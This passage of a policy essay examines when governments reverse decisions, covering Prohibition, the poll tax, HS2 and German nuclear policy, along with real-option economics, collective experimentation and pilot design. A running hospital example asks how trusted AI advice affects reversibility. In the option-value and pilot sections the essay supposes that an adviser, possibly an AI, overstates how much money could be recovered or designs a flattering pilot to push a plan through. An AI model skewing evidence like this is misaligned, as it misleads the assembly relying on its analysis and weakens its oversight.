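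Programmes ended or changed more often when control of Congress passed from one party to the other. *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws* (Ragusa and Birkhead, 2015) found a similar pattern in major repeals between 1877 and 2012. Repeal was most likely when a united party had just won power after a long time in the minority. In the paper's model, a standard increase in party unity roughly tripled the chance of repeal for the Republicans who took over Congress in 1995. Unity made no difference when a party had already controlled both chambers for ten years.

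Patashnik adds that, according to the same researchers, Congress is more likely to repeal a law that one party passed alone than one that both parties supported, even if the total vote was the same. The hospital plan had every party's support, so no party is likely to come to power determined to repeal it. Broad agreement may be a sign that a law is good, but the plan would be just as unlikely to be repealed if every party had supported it because they all heard the same mistaken advice.

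How a government funds a programme also affects how long it lasts. In the same Niskanen Center interview series, Stuart Kasdin reports that programmes needing new money from Congress every year end sooner than pensions or tax breaks, which continue unless someone acts. He was surprised to find that health and income-support programmes are relatively short-lived.

### What the survival figures leave out

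A programme can last because it works, so the survival rate alone doesn't show how often a government corrects its mistakes. Suppose that 15 of 100 programmes end within twenty years. If those 15 were the only mistakes, the government corrected every error. If 40 were mistakes and only 5 of them were among the 15, it corrected one in eight and also ended ten good programmes.

Close referendums separate the two possibilities better. A proposal that wins 51 per cent of the vote has about as much support as one that wins 49, so a lasting difference between them probably comes from the result itself. Of the more than 800 policies that voters in American states have narrowly approved or rejected since 1900, just under 80 per cent of those approved are in force after a hundred years, compared with just under 40 per cent of those rejected.

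Most states that narrowly rejected a policy did not adopt it later, which suggests that policies don't last only because they work. More likely, politicians and voters stop paying attention to a subject once the vote is over. Important policies lasted about as long as minor ones, and unlike in Stockholm, there was little sign that voters came to like a policy after it passed. Two or three percent of the vote could therefore decide whether a state has a particular law for generations.

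Survival figures can also exaggerate how much of a decision remains, because a count of repeals records a law as surviving even if much of it has been undone. In 1986 Congress lowered American tax rates and abolished many tax breaks. Mehrotra and Bayer describe how rates rose again and many of the breaks returned within a decade, although Congress never repealed the reform. The Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law of 2010, is still in force, but Scheffler (2024) shows that Congress and the courts have removed or weakened several of its most important provisions, some before they took effect.

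Patashnik argues in *Reforms at Risk* that reforms last when they break up the old arrangement of agencies and interest groups around a policy. Congress did this when it deregulated the airlines, abolishing the board that had set fares and routes. After the tax reform, however, the same committees could still grant tax breaks and the same groups could still ask for them.

### Four reversals

Prohibition shows that a high legal barrier does not always prevent reversal. The Eighteenth Amendment, ratified in 1919, banned the production, transport and sale of alcoholic drinks across the United States. Repeal required two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, but it came less than fifteen years later. *Intensity, Geography, and Time* (Mayhew and Yan, 2025) explains that the states undermined the ban before repeal. New York repealed its own enforcement law in 1923,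 and by 1926 state legislatures were allocating eight times as much money to enforcing fish and game laws as to enforcing Prohibition. Juries in many cities would not convict people charged with violating the ban.

The Depression then gave supporters of repeal a new argument, that a legal industry would provide tax revenue and jobs. The Democrats campaigned for repeal in 1932 and won, and the states ratified it in nine months. Repeal did not undo the growth of organised crime and bootlegging. Six states kept their own bans, and Mississippi's lasted until 1966.

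The British poll tax lasted a much shorter time. Margaret Thatcher's government replaced the local property tax with a flat charge on almost every adult, in Scotland in 1989 and in England and Wales in 1990, so the owner of a mansion owed as much as the gardener. Millions of people did not pay, a demonstration in London became a riot, and Conservative members of parliament feared for their seats. They forced Thatcher out in November 1990, partly over Europe, and four months later her successor's government announced that it would abolish the tax. Council tax, which again depends on property values, replaced it in 1993.

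David Butler, Andrew Adonis and Tony Travers estimated in 1994 that setting up, running and replacing the poll tax had wasted at least £1.5 billion. To lower the bills until the tax was replaced, the government raised value added tax from 15 to 17.5 per cent, and it kept that increase after the poll tax ended. Council tax bills in England still depend on what homes were worth in 1991.

In October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, cancelled Phase 2 of High Speed 2 (HS2), the planned railway north from Birmingham. He argued that the cost of HS2 had more than doubled. Prior (2024), in *HS2 to spend £100m shutting sites where work never started*, reports that contractors had done only early work, such as drilling boreholes and moving gas pipes. Almost all of the construction money for Phase 2 was therefore still unspent. The government continued with the line from London to Birmingham, where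 building was well under way.

Closing the Phase 2 sites would take three years and cost up to £100 million, according to the National Audit Office's *HS2* (2024). The Independent reports that the government was also left with £592 million of land and property, and that selling it could take years and distort local housing markets. Sales should recover some of that money, but neither figure includes earlier spending on design and surveys. By March 2026 the government had spent £46.8 billion on HS2 as a whole, including Phase 2, according to the National Audit Office's *DfT makes progress but must get reset of HS2 right this time*. The cancellation also left the existing main line north of Birmingham short of capacity. Railway Gazette reports that the transport department may have to encourage people to travel at other times or not to take the train.

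Germany has repeatedly changed course on nuclear power. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law in 2002 to phase out the country's reactors. Angela Merkel's centre-right government extended their lives by an average of twelve years in late 2010. The following March, an earthquake and tsunami caused the Fukushima accident in Japan. Merkel's government suspended the extension within days, and parliament voted that summer to close every reactor by the end of 2022. After Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, Germany kept the last three running until April 2023.

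In 2021 the German government agreed to pay power companies about 2.4 billion euros for lost output and wasted investment from the nuclear phase-out. Early on, reversing the phase-out mainly required changing closing dates, but now it would require rebuilding or replacing power stations that their owners are dismantling. In October 2025 demolition crews blew up the cooling towers at Gundremmingen in Bavaria.

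### What made these reversals possible

The table compares the circumstances of the four reversals. For Germany, it covers the abandonment of the 2010 extension.

| | Prohibition | Poll tax | HS2 Phase 2 | German extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Crime, corruption and lost tax revenue | A bill for almost every adult | Rising cost estimates | An accident in another country |
| Working alternative | Legal sale under state rules | A tax on property, as before | Existing trains and other transport projects | The earlier phase-out plan and other power stations |
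| Organised opposition | Cities, the drinks trade and several states | Non-payers and worried members of parliament | Residents on the route and critics of the cost | The Greens and the anti-nuclear movement |
| Change of leadership | New party in power | New prime minister, same party | New prime minister, same party | None |

Only Prohibition ended after the opposition won power. In the other three cases, the party that had made or backed the decision also reversed it. That party needed a way to explain its change of mind, and a new leader or an unexpected event could provide one. After Fukushima, Merkel could say that the accident had changed her view of the risk, which was easier than admitting that the extension had been wrong from the start. Supporters of the hospital plan might find it easier to change course after a new population forecast than after reading in a report that they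 should have known better.

These four cases cannot show how much each condition matters, because all of them ended in reversal. The Affordable Care Act is a useful comparison because the attempt to repeal it in 2017 failed. Republicans had campaigned against the law for seven years and controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress. They had organised opposition and a change of government, but they could not agree on a replacement. Patashnik credits Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, with helping to save the law. Millions of people depended on Medicaid, and hospitals, insurers and many state governors supported it.

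A change of government may also replace too few legislators to bring repeal. The Democrats won control of Congress in 1948 and tried to repeal the Taft–Hartley Act, a law restricting trade unions. But Mayhew and Yan point out that most members of both houses had voted for the law in 1947. The party's platforms called for full or partial repeal nine times between 1948 and 1980, but the party never achieved it.

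### Authority to act and something to fall back on

*Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of 72 works on how countries control and learn from AI, separates the authority to act on a challenge from the means of doing so. Tran calls the authority "authoritative corrigibility", which means that a well-supported challenge reaches a body that has the power to change what happens and gives reasons for its response. An advisory panel is not enough if its findings never reach the people who control the contracts. Tran calls the means "retained option value", the practical alternatives that remain after a commitment.

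Tran illustrates the difference with two imaginary hospitals that have bought a system. In one, an oversight committee can order the hospital to suspend the system, but the hospital has no safe way to operate without it. In the other, switching to a different system would be easy, but nobody has a duty to consider a complaint.

Germany is now close to the first hospital's position, since parliament could legalise nuclear power again but the country has no reactors ready to run. Prohibition was easier to reverse in practice because some large brewers had kept their plants going with near-beer and malt syrup and could sell real beer again soon after it became legal. In the first months of the hospital plan, the region would be like Tran's second hospital, with all three small hospitals open but nobody assigned to look for a mistake. After ten years, it may be unable to reopen any of the small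 hospitals, even if it has an excellent audit office by then.

Tran also suggests that a tested switch, a funded plan for continuing the service and staff who still know how to run it are good evidence that an alternative is real. A list of other suppliers or a right to end the contract is weaker evidence. The region could apply this test by moving some patients back to a small hospital for a month, instead of accepting a written assurance that it could move them.

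Tran's review is conceptual and does not estimate how often either requirement holds. He warns that a cancelled project is not proof of learning, because it may follow a budget cut. That warning applies to HS2, where cost was the main reason for the decision. Cancelling a railway that a government can no longer afford could be right, but it would not show that the government is good at finding its mistakes.

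### If the advice had come from a trusted AI system

None of these four decisions rested on AI advice, so their relevance here is a matter of inference. AI advice would probably have the least effect on harm that people experience directly. People would still receive a poll tax bill, whatever an adviser said about it. The harm from a badly placed hospital is harder to see, because it might be longer journeys and a few more deaths each year. Residents would learn about the deaths only if someone analysed the data, and they might ask the system that had recommended the plan to do the analysis.

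A working alternative is probably the condition for reversal most at risk. During Prohibition, states could try different levels of enforcement and observe each other's results. If twenty regions consult the same AI system in the same year and all close their small hospitals, none will have a neighbour that kept its small hospitals to compare itself with. They will also find it harder to hire managers and nurses with experience of running such hospitals. A mistake that one region could have corrected fairly easily might then be hard for all twenty to reverse.

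AI could weaken or strengthen the opponents of a decision. In the debates before Prohibition, about three dozen members of Congress warned that it would be impossible to enforce. When enforcement failed, voters already had an explanation from people who had predicted it. If an AI adviser persuaded every party beforehand, few people would have given such warnings. But residents of an outlying valley could use AI systems to study waiting times and prepare a challenge, which would once have required a paid expert.

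New leaders might also bring less change than before. An incoming minister normally arrives with different advisers, but if both governments use the same AI system, the new minister may get the old analysis. But AI advice could also make some reversals more likely. A newer version of the system might find an error in the old analysis, and politicians would find it easier to blame the earlier version than to blame their colleagues or the voters.

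Tran holds that a provider or sponsor should not be the only judge of whether scrutiny is useful. The region could apply this principle by having an auditor review the hospital who neither took part in the recommendation nor relies on the same AI system. It could also require the assembly to answer the auditor's findings in public.

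## What is it worth to keep the choice open?

Reversing a plan is expensive once a group has carried it out, so the group may do better to wait until it knows more before doing anything it cannot undo. In the 1970s, economists began to calculate what such a delay is worth. Their method is simple enough to use on the hospital plan, and it shows that a mistaken belief about reversibility can change the decision even if every other figure is right.

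### The irreversibility effect

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) is about natural areas that development would destroy. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter from a manual on cost–benefit analysis, illustrates their argument with a forest that a government could clear for farming. Keeping the forest is worth 320 in total if it proves valuable but only 60 if it proves ordinary, and clearing it later is worth 140 either way. A government that waits to find out can therefore get 320 or 140, while one that promises to keep the forest for ever gets 320 or 60. A government that clears it at once starts farming earlier but can never get the 320.

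Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, examined a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not averse to risk. Economists call the resulting case for caution the irreversibility effect. It requires an uncertain outcome, a step that is at least partly irreversible, and a chance to learn by waiting.

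Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to business in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. A financial option gives its owner the right to buy something later at a fixed price. A firm's opportunity to build a factory is similar, and economists call it a real option. Building the factory uses up the option, so Dixit and Pindyck count the lost option as part of the factory's cost.

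### Should the region wait a year?

The hospital plan costs 500 million and has an expected benefit of 560 million. Suppose this expected benefit comes from a 0.6 probability that the hospital will be worth 800 million and a 0.4 probability that it will be worth only 200 million, because far fewer patients will be able to reach it than the planners assumed. A year-long study would show which is true. For simplicity, money next year counts the same as money now.

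If the region builds now and can recover nothing, its expected gain is 0.6 × 800 + 0.4 × 200 − 500, or 60 million. If it waits, it will build only after good news. The delay then costs it 20 million in higher prices and lost services, so it has a 0.6 chance of gaining 280 million and otherwise gains nothing. The expected gain from waiting is therefore 168 million, almost three times the gain from building now.

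The region would miss this if it made the mistake Henry described. Using only the average benefit of 560 million, it would calculate a gain of 60 million from building now and 40 million from building next year, so it would build now. In Dixit and Pindyck's terms, the region would spend 500 million and give up an option worth 168 million, so building now costs 668 million, which is more than the expected benefit.

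Economists measure the value of the option in different ways, which can confuse readers of an adviser's report. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, separates the value of learning from the value of being able to build later. Of the 168 million, the region would gain 40 million by building a year later without learning anything. The other 128 million, which Traeger calls the quasi-option value, comes from the study. Dixit and Pindyck's measure is 108 million, the difference in value between waiting and building now. All of these figures lead to the same decision if the region uses them correctly, but adding the 108 million to the 168 million would count the same advantage twice.

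The region also needs to be very sure of success before building now is better than waiting. If none of the spending could be recovered, the chance that the hospital is worth 800 million would have to exceed about 94 per cent. If an AI adviser raised the assembly's confidence from 60 to 80 per cent, the plan would look much better, but the assembly should still wait.

### When the advice changes from "wait" to "build"

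So far the region could not recover anything. Suppose instead that it starts building, learns the truth a year later, and can abandon the project if the news is bad. The recoverable amount here includes the money it gets back and the money it no longer has to spend.

| Choice | Recoverable after bad news (million) | Expected gain (million) |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0 | 60 |
| Build now | 300 | 100 |
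| Build now | 470 | 168 |
| Build now | 500 | 180 |
| Wait a year | Does not apply | 168 |

Being able to recover up to 200 million makes no difference, because even a disappointing hospital is worth 200 million and the region would keep it. Each further 10 million that can be recovered adds 4 million to the value of building now, since the chance of needing to recover the money is 0.4. The two choices are equally good if 470 million can be recovered, and above that the region should build now.

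The region should therefore wait unless it could abandon the project for a loss of less than 30 million, or 6 per cent of the cost. This standard is hard to meet. In the earlier example of a half-built hospital, the region had spent 300 million and could get back 50 million by stopping. With the 200 million not yet spent, 250 million was recoverable, so building now would be worth 80 million. The 30 million must also include losses outside the building budget, such as the cost of replacing nurses who have left the small hospitals.

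An adviser can change the decision just by overstating how much money the region could recover. If the region believes it can recover all 500 million, it will build, expecting to gain 180 million. If it can recover only 300 million, its expected gain from building is 100 million, which is 68 million less than from waiting. If it can recover nothing, the shortfall is 108 million. This can happen even if the adviser is right about the cost, the benefit, the probabilities and the assembly's legal power to repeal the plan.

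The assembly can guard against this by calculating the switching point first. It can then ask a builder and a contract lawyer, neither of whom uses the assembly's AI system, whether the region could get out for less than 30 million. That is much easier to check than a forecast of the hospital's benefits over several decades.

### Limits of the case for waiting

Waiting is useful only if the region learns something, so a vague hope that more will be known next year does not justify a delay. The OECD chapter argues that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty. However, even an unreliable study can justify waiting. If the study might fail and leave the region to build next year on the same information as now, waiting is still the better choice as long as the study has at least a 16 per cent chance of giving a clear answer.

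Delay can also be too expensive. If building a year later cost an extra 200 million instead of 20 million, waiting would be no better than building now. Waiting may also cause losses whatever the study finds. If surgeons leave the small hospitals during the year because the hospitals' future is uncertain, the region loses them even if it then decides to keep those hospitals. Even with an extra building cost of only 20 million, a loss of this kind worth more than 108 million would make waiting the worse choice.

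In that case, acting and waiting both have irreversible effects. Climate policy has the same problem, which the economist Charles Kolstad analysed in 1996. A government that cuts emissions early may buy equipment it turns out not to need, while one that waits lets greenhouse gases build up that it cannot easily remove. The OECD chapter points out that a decision tree can include both kinds of irreversibility. But the principle of avoiding irreversible steps is no help in choosing between them. An adviser could recommend either acting or waiting as the flexible choice by mentioning only the irreversible effects of the other.

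Some information comes only from acting. A study can estimate journey times and population, but it may not show how well staff from three hospitals will work together in one. If the region could learn the hospital's value only by building it, waiting would be worth 40 million and building now would be worth 60 million, or 100 million if 300 million were recoverable. In that case, the ability to change course is a reason to build now, because it limits the loss if the project fails.

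Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved their result for all-or-nothing choices and for benefits that rise in proportion to the investment. Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that there is also a more technical exception: when people can choose how much to commit, the prospect of learning does not always favour caution. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) explains his condition, which does not involve irreversibility. It depends on how the value of committing one more unit now changes with people's beliefs about the future. Better information will push those beliefs further towards one extreme or the other. If the value is a convex function of the beliefs, meaning that its graph curves upwards, it is higher on average at the extremes than in the middle, so people who expect to learn should commit more now. If it is concave, they should commit less.

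In Epstein's example, a person decides how much to save now, later learns what return her savings will earn, and then decides how much to keep saving. Saving more now would give her more choices later. But she knows that the information will help her use her money better, which will leave her better off in later years. If she strongly prefers to spend a similar amount each year, she will want to enjoy some of that gain now. She therefore saves less than she would if she did not expect to learn the return, and ends up with less flexibility.

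Narain and colleagues think such exceptions are unusual. This one arises only when a good year does little to make up for a bad one, whereas investment evaluations normally add up the benefits across years. Their argument is persuasive for the hospital's budget but less so for patients, since better care in ten years does not make up for an unsafe emergency ward this winter.

The larger investment is sometimes the more flexible one, as another of Epstein's examples shows. A firm buys machines before it knows the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. If workers can easily replace machines, the firm can buy few machines and still produce either a little or a lot. Otherwise, it needs many machines to have that range. Similarly, a region that can easily hire temporary staff and rent clinics might keep more choices open with a small hospital, while one that cannot might do better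 to build some spare wards.

*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* gives a simpler test. The effect holds if information becomes more valuable as the decision-maker becomes more flexible. The hospital plan meets this test. Learning the truth is worth nothing if the region has built and can recover nothing, 40 million if it can recover 300 million, 120 million if it can recover everything, and 128 million if it has not yet built.

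Few researchers have estimated how large option values are for real public decisions, and their results differ. The OECD chapter cites a study of forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to other countries. It also cites a survey of only 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, in which the value people placed on learning more first was over 75 per cent of what they would pay for the improvement. A region should therefore calculate the option value from its own figures instead of assuming that flexibility is always worth a lot.

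### When a group has to use the option

Residents will vote on what to do with new information, and some may lose that vote. *Learning While Voting* (Strulovici, 2009) shows that this risk makes groups less willing to experiment than an individual would be. The hospital sum leaves the risk out because it treats the region as one person who will use the information to make the best choice for everyone.

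In his model, a group repeatedly votes between a safe policy, which pays everyone the same, and a risky policy, which pays some people more and others nothing. People can find out whether the risky policy suits them only while it is running. In one example, it pays those it suits ten times as much as the safe policy. A person deciding alone would try it even if it had only a 1 per cent chance of suiting her, because she could stop if nothing good happened. In a very large group, people would require a chance of almost 10 per cent, as they would if they expected to learn nothing, because each has so little control over later votes that the ability to learn is worth almost nothing to her.

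Voters have reason to fear two outcomes. In the loser trap, as Strulovici calls it, the policy turns out badly for them but well for a majority, who then keep it. In what he calls winner frustration, the policy suits them but a majority ends it.

The loser trap can make people refuse even free information. Suppose three towns could test a shared ambulance service for a month at no cost. Each town would learn whether a permanent service would make it 1 million better off or 4 million worse off. The two results are equally likely, and the towns' results are independent. A majority of the towns would then decide for all three.

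There are eight equally likely combinations of results. In three of them, a given town gains along with at least one other, so the service continues and the town is 1 million better off. In one, it loses while both others gain, so the service continues and the town is 4 million worse off. In the remaining four, the service stops. Each town loses 125,000 on average, so all three vote against the test. If each town could decide for itself after the test, it would gain 500,000 on average.

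If all three towns had to agree for the service to continue, each would gain an eighth of a million on average, so all three would vote for the test. Requiring unanimity removes the loser trap, but it also lets a single town end a policy that greatly helps everyone else. Strulovici proves that no fixed voting rule is best in all circumstances.

The power to stop a policy later can make a group reject one it would otherwise have accepted. Strulovici gives an example in which three voters will each either gain 0.1 or lose 1 per period. They would accept the policy with a 90.91 per cent chance of gaining if they had to choose once and for all, but they require 90.95 per cent if they can vote again as they learn.

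The reason is that each voter's result affects how the other two vote. If one voter turns out to be a loser, the policy can continue only if both others want it. Neither can then be trapped, so they let it run longer. If one voter turns out to be a winner, a second winner would complete a majority that could trap the third, so the others stop the policy sooner. The policy therefore tends to last longer when it is bad for a voter than when it is good for her. In this example the option has a negative value, but a difference of 0.04 percentage points is too small to suggest that the problem is serious in practice.

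These conflicts are weaker when people gain or lose together. If the large hospital would raise or lower survival rates for everyone, the region can use the earlier calculation much as an individual would. If it would help the main city and harm the valleys, valley residents have good reason to oppose even a study, because the city could use a favourable result to outvote them.

Strulovici also proposes that the number of votes needed to continue a policy could start low and rise on a schedule fixed in advance, as a remedy. The longer a good policy has been running, the more people should have discovered that it benefits them, so a policy that still has few supporters after several years is probably not worth keeping. In his main model, the right schedule produces the best result for the group. But voters have to commit to it at the start, because if they can choose a new threshold at each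 vote, those in control will choose one that suits them.

### Do people behave this way?

Freer, Martinelli and Wang (2019), in *Collective Experimentation*, tested a version of this theory with 96 students, who voted in groups of three. A safe project paid each student 350 tokens. A risky one had a 50 per cent chance of suiting each student, and paid 500 tokens to those it suited and 50 to the others. In each of two rounds of news, a student whom the risky project suited had a 50 per cent chance of finding out, and everyone in the group saw the news.

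Half of the students voted after each round on whether to continue. Theory predicts that their groups will always stop if exactly one of the three members has had good news after the first round, because each of the other two has to fear that the next good news will go to the other one, creating a majority without her. These groups stopped only 33 per cent of the time. Groups in which nobody had received good news should have continued, according to the theory, but they stopped 41 per cent of the time. The students do not seem to have thought much about who would control the final vote.

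This was not a strong test of that fear, because little was at stake. If everyone voted sensibly afterwards, continuing would cost each of the two uncertain students about 4 tokens on average, or roughly 20 cents. Residents who might lose their local hospital would have a much stronger reason to think ahead.

The other half of the students used the rule that theory recommends, which removes the middle vote so that a nervous majority cannot stop too early. These groups lost about 14 tokens on average compared with choosing the safe project, while groups that voted at every stage lost about 3. Many students kept voting for the risky project after two rounds without good news, when their chance of benefiting had fallen to one in five. The middle vote gave groups another chance to drop a bad project before they adopted it by mistake. Students made fewer mistakes in the final vote as they gained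 experience, but voting at every stage was still better in the last five of the 15 rounds.

An AI adviser that told each student "your chance is now one in five" might have prevented many of these mistakes, but nobody has tested this. If it worked, the rule without a middle vote might become the better one, so the best voting procedure could depend on how good the group's advice is.

### When the doubters leave

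Strulovici's voters cannot leave the group. When members can leave, the group may have the opposite problem and experiment for too long. *Endogenous Experimentation in Organizations* (Gieczewski and Kosterina, 2020) studies an organisation whose members disagree about whether a risky policy will work. As disappointing results come in, everyone becomes less confident, and the least confident members leave. The members who were most optimistic at the start remain, and they decide whether to continue the policy.

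Suppose a project board has seven members, whose initial confidence that the project will succeed ranges from 30 to 90 per cent in steps of ten points. Each member wants to stop the project if her confidence falls below 30 per cent, and resigns if it falls below 15. The board then receives a bad result that is four times as likely for a project that will fail as for one that will succeed.

| Confidence before (%) | Confidence after (%) | What the member does |
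|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | Resigns |
| 40 | 14 | Resigns |
| 50 | 20 | Votes to stop |
| 60 | 27 | Votes to stop |
| 70 | 37 | Votes to continue |
| 80 | 50 | Votes to continue |
| 90 | 69 | Votes to continue |

The five remaining members vote three to two to continue, although every member has become less confident in the policy. If the two who left had stayed, the group would have voted four to three to stop. In Gieczewski and Kosterina's model, a group can continue this way forever, even when almost nobody in the wider population would choose the policy. This is more likely when members have attractive alternatives elsewhere, because doubters then leave sooner.

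Their main example is Theranos, an American company that spent about ten years trying to build a machine that could run hundreds of medical tests on a drop of blood. Employees and directors who lost faith in it tended to leave, so they never formed a majority against its founder, Elizabeth Holmes. The company's fraud also helped it last so long.

Most residents will not leave a region because of one hospital, but members of a project board or a governing coalition can resign easily. A board that has become more united may just have lost its critics, so the assembly should not let the board that runs the project decide whether to stop it. The assembly could also require the board to report who has resigned and why.

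### Limits on what future leaders can do

A group may also doubt that its future leaders will use what they learn. Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts*, a paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, ask when a constitution should limit those leaders' early actions. In their model, an activity such as burning fossil fuels brings benefits now, but its accumulated total may pass a tipping point, after which a catastrophe can happen at any time. Nobody knows whether society has already passed the tipping point.

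Every year without a catastrophe is some evidence that the tipping point is still ahead. Suppose there is initially an even chance that society has passed it, and that if it has, society has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe each year. After five years without a catastrophe, the probability that society has passed the tipping point falls to about 25 per cent. But in the model, each new office-holder ignores this evidence and starts again from the same belief.

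Leaders who overestimate the chance that society has already passed the tipping point act recklessly because they think the damage is done. Guillouet and Martimort prove that an early cap on the activity helps in this case if the possible tipping point ahead is either near enough or far enough away. Leaders who underestimate the chance that society has passed the tipping point are too cautious, and in that case a minimum level of activity may be better than a cap.

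The model supports precaution only as a second-best solution. Leaders who learned properly from experience would not need a cap, and a cap chosen for the wrong kind of bias would make things worse. The model is also purely theoretical, and whoever writes a constitution may not know which way future leaders will be mistaken. Guillouet and Martimort suggest that independent agencies with long horizons, or legal duties to preserve what earlier governments learned, would reduce the need for caps. An AI adviser could provide some of that continuity if it kept a record of the quiet years and showed it to each new minister. Without that record, an adviser that started afresh with every minister could give each one the same outdated estimate.

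## Do pilots and staged commitments keep the choice open?

In the hospital calculation, the region waits for a study and then acts on the result. A group can also learn by carrying out part of the measure it is considering. It can run a pilot, a limited trial meant to inform the decision on the full measure, or make a staged commitment, which splits the decision into steps and lets the group continue or stop after each one. Either method keeps the choice open only if the first step teaches the group something and the group is willing to stop.

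### What a pilot has to do

A pilot has to resemble the full measure and last long enough for any harms to appear. Its organizers have to set the criteria for success beforehand and be prepared to let it fail. Stockholm's congestion charge trial did well on several of these points, since it covered the whole inner city for seven months and ended before the vote.

The hospital plan is harder to test, because the region cannot build a small-scale version of a hospital. It could close the emergency department of one small hospital for a year and send its patients to the main city. But if it chose the hospital nearest the city, where journeys would lengthen by ten minutes, it would learn little about a valley where they would lengthen by forty minutes.

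A one-year pilot may also be too short to reveal the harm. Suppose 100 of the department's patients normally die each year, and longer journeys would raise this to 110. The yearly figure typically varies by about 10 through chance, so the increase would look like an ordinary bad year. After four years there would be 440 deaths instead of 400, with a chance variation of about 20, and the harm would begin to stand out. By then the department's doctors and nurses would have found other jobs, making the closure permanent in practice.

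A pilot's value depends mainly on how likely it is to fail when the plan is bad. The table uses the earlier case of a hospital that costs 500 million, none of it recoverable, and has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 800 million and a 40 per cent chance of being worth 200 million. The region builds only if the pilot succeeds, and the gains exclude the cost of the pilot.

| Type of pilot | Good plans that pass (%) | Bad plans that pass (%) | Chance the plan is good after a pass (%) | Expected gain (million) |
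|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90 | 20 | 87 | 138 |
| Flattering | 95 | 80 | 64 | 75 |
| Cannot fail | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 |

Without any pilot, the expected gain is also 60 million. The strict pilot therefore adds 78 million and the flattering one 15 million. An assembly that mistakes the flattering pilot for the strict one will think the plan has an 87 per cent chance of being good when the true chance is 64 per cent. An adviser who wants the plan to go ahead has a reason to design a flattering pilot.

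### Policy trials in China

China has tested more policies this way than perhaps any other country. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) uses 19,812 government documents to identify 633 trials that central ministries and commissions began between 1980 and 2020. The trials lasted a little over two years on average. About 54 per cent of the policies became national, so failure was a real possibility. Officials usually let a failed trial fade away without cancelling it.

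The commission that guides many of these trials asks for a balanced spread of sites, but 81 per cent of the trials took place in areas richer on average than the areas left out. Local leaders with good prospects of promotion joined more trials. A ministry's trials in a province also increased by about 29 per cent when its new minister had once worked there full-time. Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of the bias towards richer places to such political incentives.

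Local governments also tried harder than usual during a trial. They raised spending in the relevant policy area by about 5 per cent, and by more where the local leader had most to gain from promotion. When the same policies went national, spending did not rise in the places that had not taken part in the trials.

The central government did not fully allow for any of this. If a trial county's land revenue doubled for reasons unrelated to the policy, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. Once policies went national, their effect on economic growth was 74 per cent smaller outside the trial sites. That figure is an average for economic growth in one country, so it can't be applied to a hospital, but it gives an idea of how much a trial can overstate a policy's wider effect.

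One reform let provinces deal directly with counties, bypassing the cities in between. The first trial counties were relatively rich and grew faster under the reform, while poorer counties did worse. Wang and Yang estimate that the gains and losses would have roughly cancelled out nationwide. The government never adopted the reform nationally, so the trial may have worked in the end, but by then it had lasted more than a decade and included 1,246 counties.

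*Fixed Effects as Generated Regressors* (2026) suggests a more innocent reason for choosing strong sites, which is that places good at organising reforms and adjusting the details can produce useful experience for everyone else. This makes sense if the aim is to learn how to run a policy, but their results will exaggerate how much the policy achieves. The explanation also does not fit the trials very well, because complex policies should benefit most from capable sites, yet Wang and Yang found slightly more bias in trials that involved a single ministry.

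Policies also spread for reasons other than good results. Luo, Wang and Yang (2026) report in *Laboratories of Autocracy* that adoption of a local policy falls by about 40 per cent as soon as the politician who created it leaves office. If other cities were responding only to evidence that the policy worked, the politician's departure should have made little difference.

None of this shows that China would have done better without trials, and Wang and Yang leave that question open. Even a pilot that makes a policy look better than it is can reveal that the policy would be disastrous.

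### Effects that shrink at scale

Results also shrink in countries with very different politics. In 2022 the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos studied nudges, small changes such as a reworded letter or a reminder. In trials published in academic journals, nudges increased the share of people who took the desired action by an average of 8.7 percentage points. In 126 trials, including all those run by two large American nudge units, the average was 1.4 points. They attribute about 70 per cent of the gap to journals' preference for striking results. An adviser, human or AI, that learns about a policy from published research will therefore tend to expect too much of it.

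Results from early sites can also be misleading. Hunt Allcott studied an American programme that sent households reports comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. Results from the first ten sites overstated the savings at the next 101, partly because the first utilities to join served more environmentally minded customers.

A change of management can be enough to remove a pilot's effect. In a Kenyan experiment, schools received an extra teacher on a short contract. Pupils' test scores rose where an international charity ran the scheme, but not where the government ran it. The hospital plan could likewise succeed as a pilot under the region's best managers, then fail after they moved on.

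This bias is not inevitable. Wang and Yang cite research on microcredit and cash-transfer experiments in which the choice of sites caused little distortion.

### English pilots that came after the decision

A carefully designed pilot cannot help much if ministers have already made up their minds. Ettelt, Mays and Allen (2015), in *Policy experiments*, studied three pilots that England's Department of Health began in the mid-2000s, using 56 documents and 31 interviews. Two included randomised trials. One of these, with more than 1,300 participants, gave people who needed social care a budget to arrange their own support. The other, with more than 6,000, tested equipment for monitoring patients at home.

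Before the first trial of individual budgets had finished, the care minister announced that they would be introduced nationwide. One of the evaluators, who had believed the decision depended on the results, was astonished. When the researchers presented their draft findings, which were less favourable than officials had expected, some people in the room refused to believe them.

Officials had called the home-monitoring scheme a "demonstrator" because the word "pilot" suggested something that would end. The government published headline results before the researchers' own papers appeared, and the prime minister, David Cameron, called the trial a huge success. The full results showed fewer deaths and hospital admissions among users, but according to a later analysis, the equipment was not cost-effective when added to standard care.

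Ettelt and colleagues conclude that the department wanted the trials more to persuade the Treasury and sceptical doctors than to find out whether the policies worked. Three pilots, chosen with the help of officials, cannot show how common this is. But officials had reason to offer their best examples, and these trials were unusually rigorous.

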